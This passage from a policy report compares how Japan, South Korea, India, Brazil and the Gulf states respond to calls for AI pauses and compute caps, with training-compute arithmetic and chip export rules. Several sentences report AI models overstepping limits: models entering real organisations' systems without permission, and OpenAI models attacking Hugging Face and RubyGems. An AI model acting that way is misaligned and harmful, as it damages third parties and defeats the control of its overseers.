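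The signers of the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and many did. Naver issued one in 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have published theirs. The commitments worked better than most voluntary promises in that outsiders can now read what these companies say they will do.

The promise to stop has held up less well. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that it made little sense to stop while competitors went ahead. Connor Martin raised the same problem about the September call for restraint. Companies also judge their own compliance, as the July dispute over OpenAI's "critical" tier showed.

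At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries, including Japan and South Korea, and from the EU also said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit in France. The Paris summit's statement included no such thresholds. The Call for Control raised the idea again in September 2026.

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, as the companies had promised at the summit. It does not require them to stop if the safeguards fail, which was the most important part of the promise.

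### Different reasons for the same choice

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Law on frontier models | None with binding duties; a review is under way | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP |
| Penalty | None | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order |
| Call for Control at launch | Not signed | Not signed |
| Paris Call | Signed | Not on the published lists |
| Main aim | Wider use of AI in industry and government; robots | A place among the top three AI powers |
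| Statement on a pause or cap | None found | Science minister opposes slowing Korea down |
| Position on the scale | Backs testing and reporting | Backs testing and reporting |

Japan's government talks mainly about using AI. It faces a shortage of workers and wants companies and ministries to adopt AI faster, so it worries that strict rules would discourage them. It could probably tolerate a ceiling on the largest training runs if American and Chinese models of today's quality remained available, because Japanese hospitals and car factories need to make good use of present models more urgently than they need the next frontier model.

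South Korea wants to build frontier models as well as use them. Bae and Ha argue that a country without its own frontier AI will depend on those that have it for both security and industry. Carney drew a similar lesson when the US export ban made Anthropic switch off two models. A pause could help Korea catch up at first, but a permanent cap would limit how far it could ever advance, and countries already at the limit would keep the advantages of getting there early.

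That difference suggests which terms might interest each government. Japan would want continued access to existing models and a leading role for the Hiroshima process. South Korea would need a ceiling high enough for its own companies to keep growing, and some assurance that the ceiling would also bind the United States and China. Neither government has said it would accept such a deal.

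## India: "not at the frontier", so no reason to pause

South Korea's science minister refused to slow down because his country is trying to reach the frontier, but officials in India gave almost the opposite reason. On 21 September 2026, the day Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control, sources at India's IT ministry told the news agency Press Trust of India that the country had no reason to pause its research because "we are not at the frontier end of it". According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), their aim from the beginning had been applications and models that work for India's own people, not necessarily frontier models.

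The officials' remarks are the clearest answer to the slowdown debate to come out of New Delhi, but the officials were anonymous, so their words carry less weight than a minister's. They also addressed only the narrow question of whether India would slow its own work. They said that the problem arises with frontier models, but not what the American and Chinese companies that build them should do about it. No statement by a named Indian minister for or against a pause or a compute cap has come to light. India was not on the launch list of the Call for Control and is not on the published lists for the Paris Call, and it has not explained either absence.

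### Rules for using AI

The same officials said they were concerned about safety. When a reporter asked about AI agents that had acted beyond their instructions, they replied that companies must already report such cases as cyber incidents, and that the ministry was tightening the deadline and required content for these reports. Rules from 2022 give companies six hours after noticing an incident to tell CERT-In, the national computer emergency team.

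This duty places India at "backs testing and reporting" on the scale in the first section, though only just, because no Indian law requires anyone to test a frontier model before release. The duty also wouldn't cover a model that escaped from a test in California without touching an Indian system, so the government would probably learn about the escape from the news. It could make reporting such incidents a condition of selling AI in India, but it is not known to have proposed this.

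Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, said on 17 September that every new technology needs regulation, mainly to keep users safe. He thought it was easier to imagine what safety requires for nuclear technology than for AI, because nuclear technology is physical. States limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling who may hold enriched uranium. Chips are physical too, and a cap on computing hardware would apply the same idea to AI, though Vaishnaw did not extend his comparison to such a cap.

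In December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing laws rather than pass an AI law. On 9 July 2026 S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said it would start drafting AI regulation, a change that IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) called significant. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on "safety related to AI use" (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks now justified a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

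By 6 December the consultation paper was late. The ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Delaying India's own rules for this reason fits badly with the September answer, less than three months earlier, when officials treated frontier models as other countries' business.

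None of Vaishnaw's remarks suggests that the paper will limit training. His main example in October was deepfakes. He wanted a "techno-legal solution", in which technical safeguards do some of what the law would otherwise have to do, and he expected industry to take the main responsibility. His concern, like France's in 2023, is mostly with how people use AI.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees, about US$1.2 billion. According to The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead*, the mission aimed to end the concentration of computing power, data and models in a few hands. Its budget for 2026–27 is much smaller, at 1,000 crore rupees, according to Omkar's *India's Multilayered, Decentralised and Principle-Driven AI Governance Framework*. That is about US$110 million for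 models, start-ups and computing together, less than the $140 million estimated earlier for a single run of 10^26 FLOP.

Private companies own most of the mission's chips. The mission approves these companies as suppliers and pays part of the price, so that start-ups and universities can rent chips below the market rate. By July 2026 it had approved 15 suppliers and 237 projects, and had allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time. It had also chosen 20 proposals for sovereign models, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) lists among them two models from the start-up Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and others for speech, video and Indian languages.

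Suppose that someone had put all those hours into a single training run on H100 chips:

- 9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 3.3 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP is about 75 times higher. Even if the mission had given out five times as many hours as it reported, the total would not reach the 10^26 FLOP at which South Korea's safety duties begin. The different kinds of limit would therefore affect India very differently:

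| Limit | Likely effect on India's programme |
|---|---|
| Pause on systems more powerful than today's best | No effect on training at the present scale, but Indian users would wait longer for the next foreign models |
| Cap of 10^27 FLOP per run | None for years, unless India decides to build frontier models |
| Limit of eight top chips outside monitoring | Inspectors would watch all the mission's suppliers and many university laboratories |
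| Halt at a capability threshold | None, unless an Indian model showed the dangerous ability |

Business Standard argued that slowing down could delay capabilities India is still building. That is true of a pause India imposed on itself or a strict limit on hardware, but mostly not of a ceiling on the largest training runs.

In January 2026, the government's economists wrote in the annual Economic Survey that "pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary" for a country short of capital, computing power and energy (Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*). At Davos that month, Vaishnaw similarly argued that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could do most of the useful work. If they are right, India would give up little by accepting a limit on scale.

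India would lose more from a delay in foreign models. OpenAI counted about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in early 2026, and many Indian companies build their products on American models. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concluded from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most countries. During a pause, Indian companies could keep building on existing models, but improvements would come more slowly.

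### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The signers of its joint declaration held that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026)). The declaration has seven themes, including economic growth, science, secure and trusted systems, and "democratising" AI resources, which means spreading access to computing power, data and models.

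The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier, signed the New Delhi declaration, as did Britain and China. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) counted 88 signatory countries, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) counted more than 90 signatories, including international organisations. The principles are voluntary, which probably helps explain why so many signed. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) credited the organisers with a bold start but complained of "gaping silences", and asked whether the declaration would become a ceremonial footnote.

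Leading AI developers made separate voluntary commitments at the summit to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. An Indian farmer who asks for advice in Marathi may gain more from these than from the commitments made in Seoul in 2024, but the new commitments do nothing to slow a dangerous training run.

In an article on the reasoning behind the summit, Kavita Bhatia, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, and a colleague argued that developing countries need wider access to computing power and data to turn from "AI takers" into "AI makers" (The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* (2026)). An eight-chip limit would conflict directly with that aim. Nachiappan (2026), in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, also saw the summit as a way for India to strengthen its technology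 and supply-chain partnerships while speaking for the Global South.

Some speakers in New Delhi did want to slow down. On 20 February Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, warned of a "cut-throat race" towards superintelligence and called for a slowdown. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, thought policymakers would occasionally need pauses for testing and auditing. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) lists ministers from Singapore and Malaysia on the same panel, but none from India.

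### Access at the United Nations

Indian diplomats took the summit's priorities to the UN. The General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio chairs jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. In June India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, told them that risks deserved rigorous study but "should not become the sole focus" of their work, and asked them to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit (Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He also wanted the panel to avoid "policy prescription". If the panel follows that advice, it could not recommend a pause even if it found that models were becoming uncontrollable.

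At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said that governance must preserve human oversight and prevent misuse. He also said that divisions between states should not allow "technology to outrun diplomacy", which is close to the worry behind the slowdown proposals. But he offered a different remedy, saying that "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps" before the Global South could take a meaningful part in governing AI (The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*). If governments followed that order literally, the countries with the least capacity would have their say last, perhaps after the models they worry about had already spread.

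India took the same position in its plans for the General Assembly session that opened in September. The plans include "National Sovereignty" among five principles for AI and give member states the leading role in any framework (Permanent Mission of India's *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA* (2026)). A compute cap would need inspectors with access to data centres, and a government that gives sovereignty this much weight would probably negotiate hard over who they were.

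### The BRICS declaration

On 12 September the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a declaration at their summit in New Delhi. The full text is in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). Its first 31 paragraphs, mostly on reforming international institutions and current conflicts, do not mention AI. Later, according to the summary Zhang (2026) wrote for China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, the leaders recognise that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development.

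The leaders also asked for access, safety, security and cooperation, particularly for the Global South. Their foreign ministers had similarly called for more accessible AI resources in May (The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026)). In 2025, BRICS leaders had wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance.

The Indian writer Mithun MK criticised the result two days later in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026). He objected that the leaders had recognised AI's risks but "offered no restraint on frontier development", and had listed safety as one item beside access, innovation and growth.

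His complaint is partly unfair, because Amodei published his call for a slowdown on the day the leaders adopted the declaration, and diplomats settle such texts in advance. But they had known about the Hugging Face break-in since July, and about the staff statement that followed it. Two BRICS members, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Call for Control nine days later, so BRICS membership did not stop them from asking for more.

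### Jaishankar on divides and national strength

In New York that month, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told ministers from the Global South that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026)). On 26 September he told the General Assembly that each nation has a right to develop its own models and deployment strategies, "consistent with its national goals and priorities". He also said that technology meant to bring hope had become a source of anxiety, and that the misuse of AI was worsening bias (Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026)).

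Jaishankar's assertion of a right to develop one's own models is the closest any Indian minister has come to stating a principle against a cap. Read strictly, that right would rule out any cap India had not accepted. But he was speaking about national choice and did not mention a pause, and states regularly accept treaty limits on things they otherwise have a right to do.

By November he was calling India's self-reliance policies "the building blocks of a foreign policy" (Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* (2026)). On 3 December he told a technology summit in New Delhi that the world was in an "unstable equilibrium". He said governments had once guarded nuclear and space technology closely, but commercial and open-source technology now spreads too fast for any country to control the international order as before. He cited the Houthis' use of AI as an example of how a weaker party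 can catch up (Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) also reported that he called for stronger national capabilities and trusted partners in response.

His description fits finished open models better than the training of new ones, since only a few companies can afford to train models at the frontier. The Houthi example could support a limit on training or release, because a government has little chance of withdrawing a dangerous model once an armed group has downloaded it.

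### The argument in steps

The IT ministry's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The dangers behind the calls for a slowdown come from frontier models.
2. India does not build frontier models. It builds applications and smaller models for its own people.
3. A country has reason to pause only the work that creates the danger.
4. Therefore India has no reason to pause its own research.

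The officials' conclusion follows from reasonable premises. Smaller models can also do harm, for example by producing deepfakes, but nobody proposes pausing training to prevent that. The officials hedged a little by saying that India does "not necessarily" aim at the frontier, and a later government could change course. By the arithmetic above, though, the mission's projects are far from the frontier.

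As in South Korea's case, hardly anyone had asked India itself to pause. Its not being at the frontier has no bearing on the open question of whether it should support a pause or a cap for the companies that are. An argument against supporting one would need a further premise, such as that a limit would hurt India or that what happens at the frontier does not concern it. A strict hardware limit would hurt India, but it is doubtful that a ceiling on the largest runs would. The ministry has contradicted the second premise twice, by tightening its reporting rules after the agent incidents and by delaying its paper because of advanced models.

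Other governments make similar arguments. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) found India's priorities understandable, since wider adoption and its consequences concern the country more immediately than the frontier does. But a government that puts adoption first can still have a view on the models its people adopt.

### The case for an Indian call to pause

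MK starts with the risks India faces even though it doesn't build frontier models. He argues that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they have to absorb the disruption. He relies on incidents that had already happened, not on predictions of human extinction. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models got into real organisations' systems without permission. Reuters had reported that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. India is exposed to such attacks because they can reach its banks as easily as American ones when the code is widely used.

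He wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a limited agreement with these terms:

- companies admit independent evaluators, who can see training systems, safety practices and incident reports;
- governments agree on capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a temporary halt;
- third parties inspect compliance, and the agreement has a fixed review date;
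- restraint comes with wider access, publicly funded computing and systems for local languages.

This would put India at "backs action at capability thresholds", which goes further than any joint text from the autumn. The last condition responds to the government's own worry. Without it, MK writes, a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

How a pause would affect India depends on its design. A temporary pause above today's best models would give Indian developers the same chance to catch up as Korean ones, but the leading companies would keep their customers and chips, so access matters as much as room to train. A permanent hardware limit would be much worse for India. Indian governments have refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else. No minister is known to have compared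 that treaty with a compute cap, but any cap that left the leading American and Chinese companies with what they already had would invite the comparison.

MK's plan is weakest on bargaining power. Trump had rejected a slowdown, and an Indian proposal would not have changed his mind. At the BRICS summit Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI, which would spread capable models more widely and make them harder to recall. However, India could ask companies for incident reports and evaluation results in return for access to its large market, without waiting for the US to act. At the UN it could press for agreed thresholds when the Global Dialogue meets again in 2027, though its diplomats would first have to accept a scientific panel that is free to recommend a halt.

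## Brazil: regulation at home and a UN role abroad

India's officials treated frontier models as other countries' business. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, fears that AI will escape human control, but he has not asked for a pause or a cap on computing power either. His government wants strict rules on how people use AI, a UN-led system to govern it, and more data centres in Brazil.

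### Lula's warnings

On 25 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Lula spoke at a ceremony for a fertiliser plant in Três Lagoas. He called AI a "monster" that would slip beyond human understanding and regulate itself. He said it would soon no longer need people, who would then be losing control of something they had created (Emilio (2026), in *Lula alerta para risco da IA*). He presented this as intuition and called for human intelligence to stay at the centre of decisions.

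Lula's UN speeches are more about power than about AI escaping human control. In 2024 he told the General Assembly that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge", with control passing to a few companies in even fewer countries (*Speech by President Lula* (2024)). A year later he mostly discussed online platforms. He said that regulating them did not restrict free speech, and that Brazil was counting on multilateral governance to reduce the risks of AI (*Discurso do presidente Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva* (2025)).

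On 22 September 2026, the day after the Call for Control came out, Lula accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries". Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) also quoted his complaint that they were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. He said that not regulating big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission". Trump spoke next and rejected global control of AI. Both men were campaigning, Lula for re-election and Trump for the midterms (Pizarro, *Lula x Trump*, 2026), so each had a reason to emphasize their differences.

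Lula's complaint about an AI race is the closest he has come to the slowdown debate, but he asked for rules rather than a slowdown.

No known statement by a Brazilian minister or text from the foreign ministry takes a position on Amodei's plan, a pause or a compute cap. Lula's foreign policy adviser, Celso Amorim, who cannot commit the government, said in June that states must not give up their power to regulate digital platforms (Brazil 247's *Celso Amorim defende regulação das big techs e alerta para riscos* (2026)). In the text of his November address to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, Lula argued that big technology companies cannot override national sovereignty and that Brazil will not let others extract its minerals without adding value in Brazil (The Rio Times' *Lula Text Says Big Tech Power Is a Threat* (2026)).

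### The Rio statement of July 2025

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025 and used the Rio de Janeiro summit to get the group's first leaders' statement devoted to AI governance (Sun (2025), in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*). The leaders adopted it on 6 July, alongside their general declaration.

At their Rio summit, BRICS leaders called for global governance of AI "with the United Nations at its core" (MLex, *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit*, 2025). The attraction for Brazil is that every state has a seat in the General Assembly, whereas the G7 wrote its code of conduct for AI developers without Brazil, and the laboratories write their own safety policies.

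Much of the rest of the statement covers development and access. The leaders agreed on guidelines for fair access to AI, open to all countries whatever their level of economic development. Lula said at the summit that AI must not become a "tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). The leaders also backed open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI* listed sovereignty, development and ethical responsibility as the underlying principles.

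BRICS leaders said little about frontier risks in the AI paragraph of their *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025). They called AI a "milestone opportunity" for development and wanted governance to "mitigate potential risks", but did not name any. They did not ask for a pause, compute cap or capability threshold. Their emphasis on access, like that of the New Delhi summit seven months later, points away from a limit on hardware.

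Lula wants a UN-centred process for governing AI, yet he told the General Assembly in 2026 that the UN's credibility "has never been so low" and that the Security Council does not fulfil its role (*President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026)). He also wants to reform the UN, but the Council has resisted reform for decades, while companies release new frontier models every few months.

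Lula has kept to the demand anyway. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he said that control of algorithms and digital infrastructure by a few "is not innovation but domination". LatestLY reported that he mentioned BRICS and other forums but wanted the UN to remain the central one. In June he tied multilateral governance to digital sovereignty, arguing that countries should be able to choose their own technological paths (Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026)). Like the Indian foreign minister's "right" to develop models, that principle would be hard to reconcile with a cap designed by other states.

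### The AI bill in Congress

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, began in the Senate, which passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still drafting their text and that he wanted a deal with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate has the last word on any changes, so a text it has not agreed to could fail at the final step. In July the vote was delayed again, until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). No vote is known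 to have followed.

The Senate's version sorts AI by the risk of its use. It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities and autonomous weapons, and puts extra duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring and medical diagnosis. It also has a section on general-purpose and generative AI. A developer whose system poses a "systemic risk", which the senators defined by its possible harm to fundamental rights, would have to do several things before selling it:

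1. describe the model and document the tests used to find foreseeable risks;
2. document the risks that remain after development;
3. use only training data that it obtained lawfully, and publish a summary of that data.

The senators set no FLOP figure in the bill. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a developer in Brazil could carry out the 2 × 10^27 FLOP run described in the first section without asking permission or notifying anyone. The exemption would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, at least until the model left the company's own systems.

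The bill's copyright rules affect training most directly. Developers would have to pay authors and artists for protected works used to train commercial models. Technology companies have fought this requirement hard. It could make training in Brazil more expensive but would not limit the size of any model.

A company could be fined up to 50 million reais (about US$9 million) per violation, more than 400 times the South Korean maximum. The regulator could also suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, temporarily or permanently, which is the closest any Brazilian text comes to a halt. As in South Korea, only a breach of the rules would trigger a suspension, not a dangerous test result.

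Brazilian authorities have moved faster on particular uses. The electoral court already bans deepfakes in campaigns. In June a Chamber committee approved a separate bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)).

### Tax relief for data centres

In September 2025 Lula signed a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress confirms it, to create a special tax regime for data centres called Redata. It suspended federal taxes on servers and other equipment, including import duty on items that Brazilian industry does not make. In return, a company had to:

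- offer at least 10 per cent of its capacity to the Brazilian market;
- invest 2 per cent of the value of its purchases in research and development in Brazil;
- run on clean or renewable power and meet a strict limit on water use.

The government argued that companies were processing about 60 per cent of Brazil's data abroad, partly because taxes made Brazilian data centres expensive. The measure lapsed in February 2026, after the Chamber had passed a replacement bill but before the Senate had voted on it. No later Senate approval is known.

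These conditions govern where a data centre's capacity and power come from and who benefits from them, but they don't limit how much compute a company may install or what it may train. A hardware cap would work against Redata, which gives companies a financial incentive to bring in the machines that a cap would ration.

Brazil also plans public computing. Its national AI plan for 2024 to 2028 is worth 23 billion reais, of which 5.79 billion is for infrastructure and development, including a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five fastest. Only about 103 million is for regulation and governance, less than half a per cent of the total. Suppose the government spent the whole infrastructure share on H100-class chips, at the price assumed earlier for Canada:

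- 5.79 billion reais ÷ 5.67 reais to the dollar ≈ US$1.02 billion
- US$1.02 billion ÷ US$45,000 ≈ 23,000 chips
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 23,000 chips ≈ 126 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP
- ten times as long, about three and a half years, for 10^27 FLOP

This is far more than Brazil will put into one machine, and Aguirre's cap would hardly affect even a machine that large. Brazil could therefore accept a ceiling on the largest training runs without changing its own plans much.

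### Absent from both joint texts

Brazil did not sign the Call for Control in September. There is no record that it has joined since, but Finland's president has not published a later list. Brazil is also missing from the published lists for the Paris Call. The government is not known to have explained either absence.

The September Call has no obvious conflict with Brazil's positions. The leaders asked UN member states to explore an international institution, which suits Lula's preference for the UN, and the testing they wanted before release resembles what the Senate's bill would require. Lula may have wanted a text that also dealt with the power of technology companies, which the Call leaves out, but that is a guess.

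Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but it was not among the countries whose ministers agreed in Seoul the next year to work on shared risk thresholds. In December 2025 Lula sent Congress a bill to set up the regulatory system on which PL 2338 depends, because only the president may propose new duties for federal agencies. His government therefore supports the legislation, including its duties to test and document general-purpose models. This places Brazil in the category "backs testing and reporting", though the evidence is weaker than a signature or a law in force would be.

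### Strict on use, open on building

| Brazilian measure | What it regulates | Effect on a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral court's rules, in force | Deepfakes in campaigns | None |
| Consumer bill, passed by one committee | Automated decisions about consumers | None |
| PL 2338/2023, in the Chamber | Banned and high-risk uses; sale of general-purpose models | Payment for protected works; tests and documents before sale |
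| Redata, lapsed; replacement bill in Congress | Power, water and domestic share of data centres | Cheaper hardware, if the owner qualifies |

These measures are consistent if one accepts two of Lula's premises. The first is that AI does its harm where people use it, such as in hospitals, courts and elections, where Brazilian regulators can reach the users. The second is that having so few AI developers is itself harmful. If both are true, restricting who may build AI would worsen that concentration and add little to the protection that rules on use already give.

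The second premise is a good objection to an eight-chip limit but a poor one to a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per training run, because that ceiling would for now restrict only the companies whose power Lula complains about.

The first premise conflicts with what he said in Três Lagoas. If AI is going to escape its makers' control, the danger begins in the laboratory, probably one outside Brazil, and rules on how hospitals or campaigns use AI would come too late. The suspension power in PL 2338 would help only while a company still controlled the model, and the open-source sharing that BRICS leaders asked for in Rio would put more models beyond the reach of that power.

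Brazil has accepted limits on its nuclear technology. Its constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes, and since 1991 it has run a joint agency with Argentina, its former nuclear rival, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Brazil stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1998 because, like India, it considered the treaty unfair to states without nuclear weapons. It still refuses the International Atomic Energy Agency's additional protocol, which allows stricter inspections, arguing that the nuclear powers have not disarmed as they promised. No Brazilian official is known to have applied this history to AI, but it suggests that Brazil objects less to limits and inspectors than to rules that bind newcomers more tightly than the countries already ahead.

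## The Gulf states: hosting frontier computing while signing calls for control

The US government decides who in the Gulf may receive advanced AI chips, so the Gulf monarchies already face the kind of limit that Brazil objects to, one designed by another state. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are still spending heavily on AI data centres, which they want as a source of income after oil and gas. In September the foreign ministers of the UAE and Bahrain signed the Call for Control, and in November Bahrain also signed the Paris Call.

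### The campus in Abu Dhabi and its neighbours

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, leads the largest project, the UAE-US AI Campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The UAE and US presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes the first phase as part of the largest such deployment outside the United States. The UAE promised matching investment in America (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

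The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies for $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026, and that schedule had not changed by late October, when G42's chief executive presented AI services as a possible Emirati export (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026)). No announcement that this capacity is running has been found.

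In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Because of the war, the Emirati authorities now expect to spread the later phases across the country and may put some buildings underground, according to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Electricity is another constraint, as the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

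Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain planned more than 6 GW and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that sum would pay for about 80 MW, little more than one per cent of the plan, though Humain can also borrow. Humain's first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were to start at up to 100 MW each.

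Qatar started later. In December 2025, Qai, an AI company set up by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, agreed on a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Some of that money may go to data centres outside Qatar, and the total capacity in gigawatts is not known.

To compare these plans with a compute cap, the gigawatts have to become FLOP. Suppose that each new chip draws 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and does 10^15 useful operations a second, two and a half times the figure used earlier for the H100. A single training run that used a whole site would then take:

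| Capacity | Chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW, the first stage of Stargate UAE | 80,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 1 GW, all of Stargate UAE | 400,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 5 GW, the whole campus | 2 million | 14 hours | 6 days |

These times are minimums, because much of the capacity will go to running models for customers. Even so, the first stage alone would put more training power in Abu Dhabi than the public programmes of Canada, India and Brazil could buy combined.

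### Washington's licences

American companies design the chips for these sites, and US export law determines where they may go. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited most countries, including those in the Gulf, to about 50,000 H100s each until the end of 2027, apart from chips under special authorisations. Few governments have come closer to legally capping computing hardware, although the rule would have bound other countries and not the United States. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

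Since then Washington has made the decisions company by company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By the arithmetic above, each company would need 33 days with that many chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and about eleven months for Aguirre's 10^27.

The UAE got better terms on 10 July 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups may receive advanced chips there without a licence:

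- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or must apply to join the list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrected some press coverage that had described the hardware as licence-free for the whole country. The most important deadline is the one for G42 and Core42, which must become American companies by then or apply again to keep their status. G42 is at the centre of the UAE's AI ambitions, and becoming American is the easiest way for it to keep its supply of chips.

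The Emirati ambassador welcomed the new status as a sign of decades of dependable cooperation (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain received no such exemption. The Commerce Department still enforces its licence requirement for a group of countries that has long included all three, so Humain's 6 GW, roughly 2.4 million chips on the same assumptions, depends on further American approvals.

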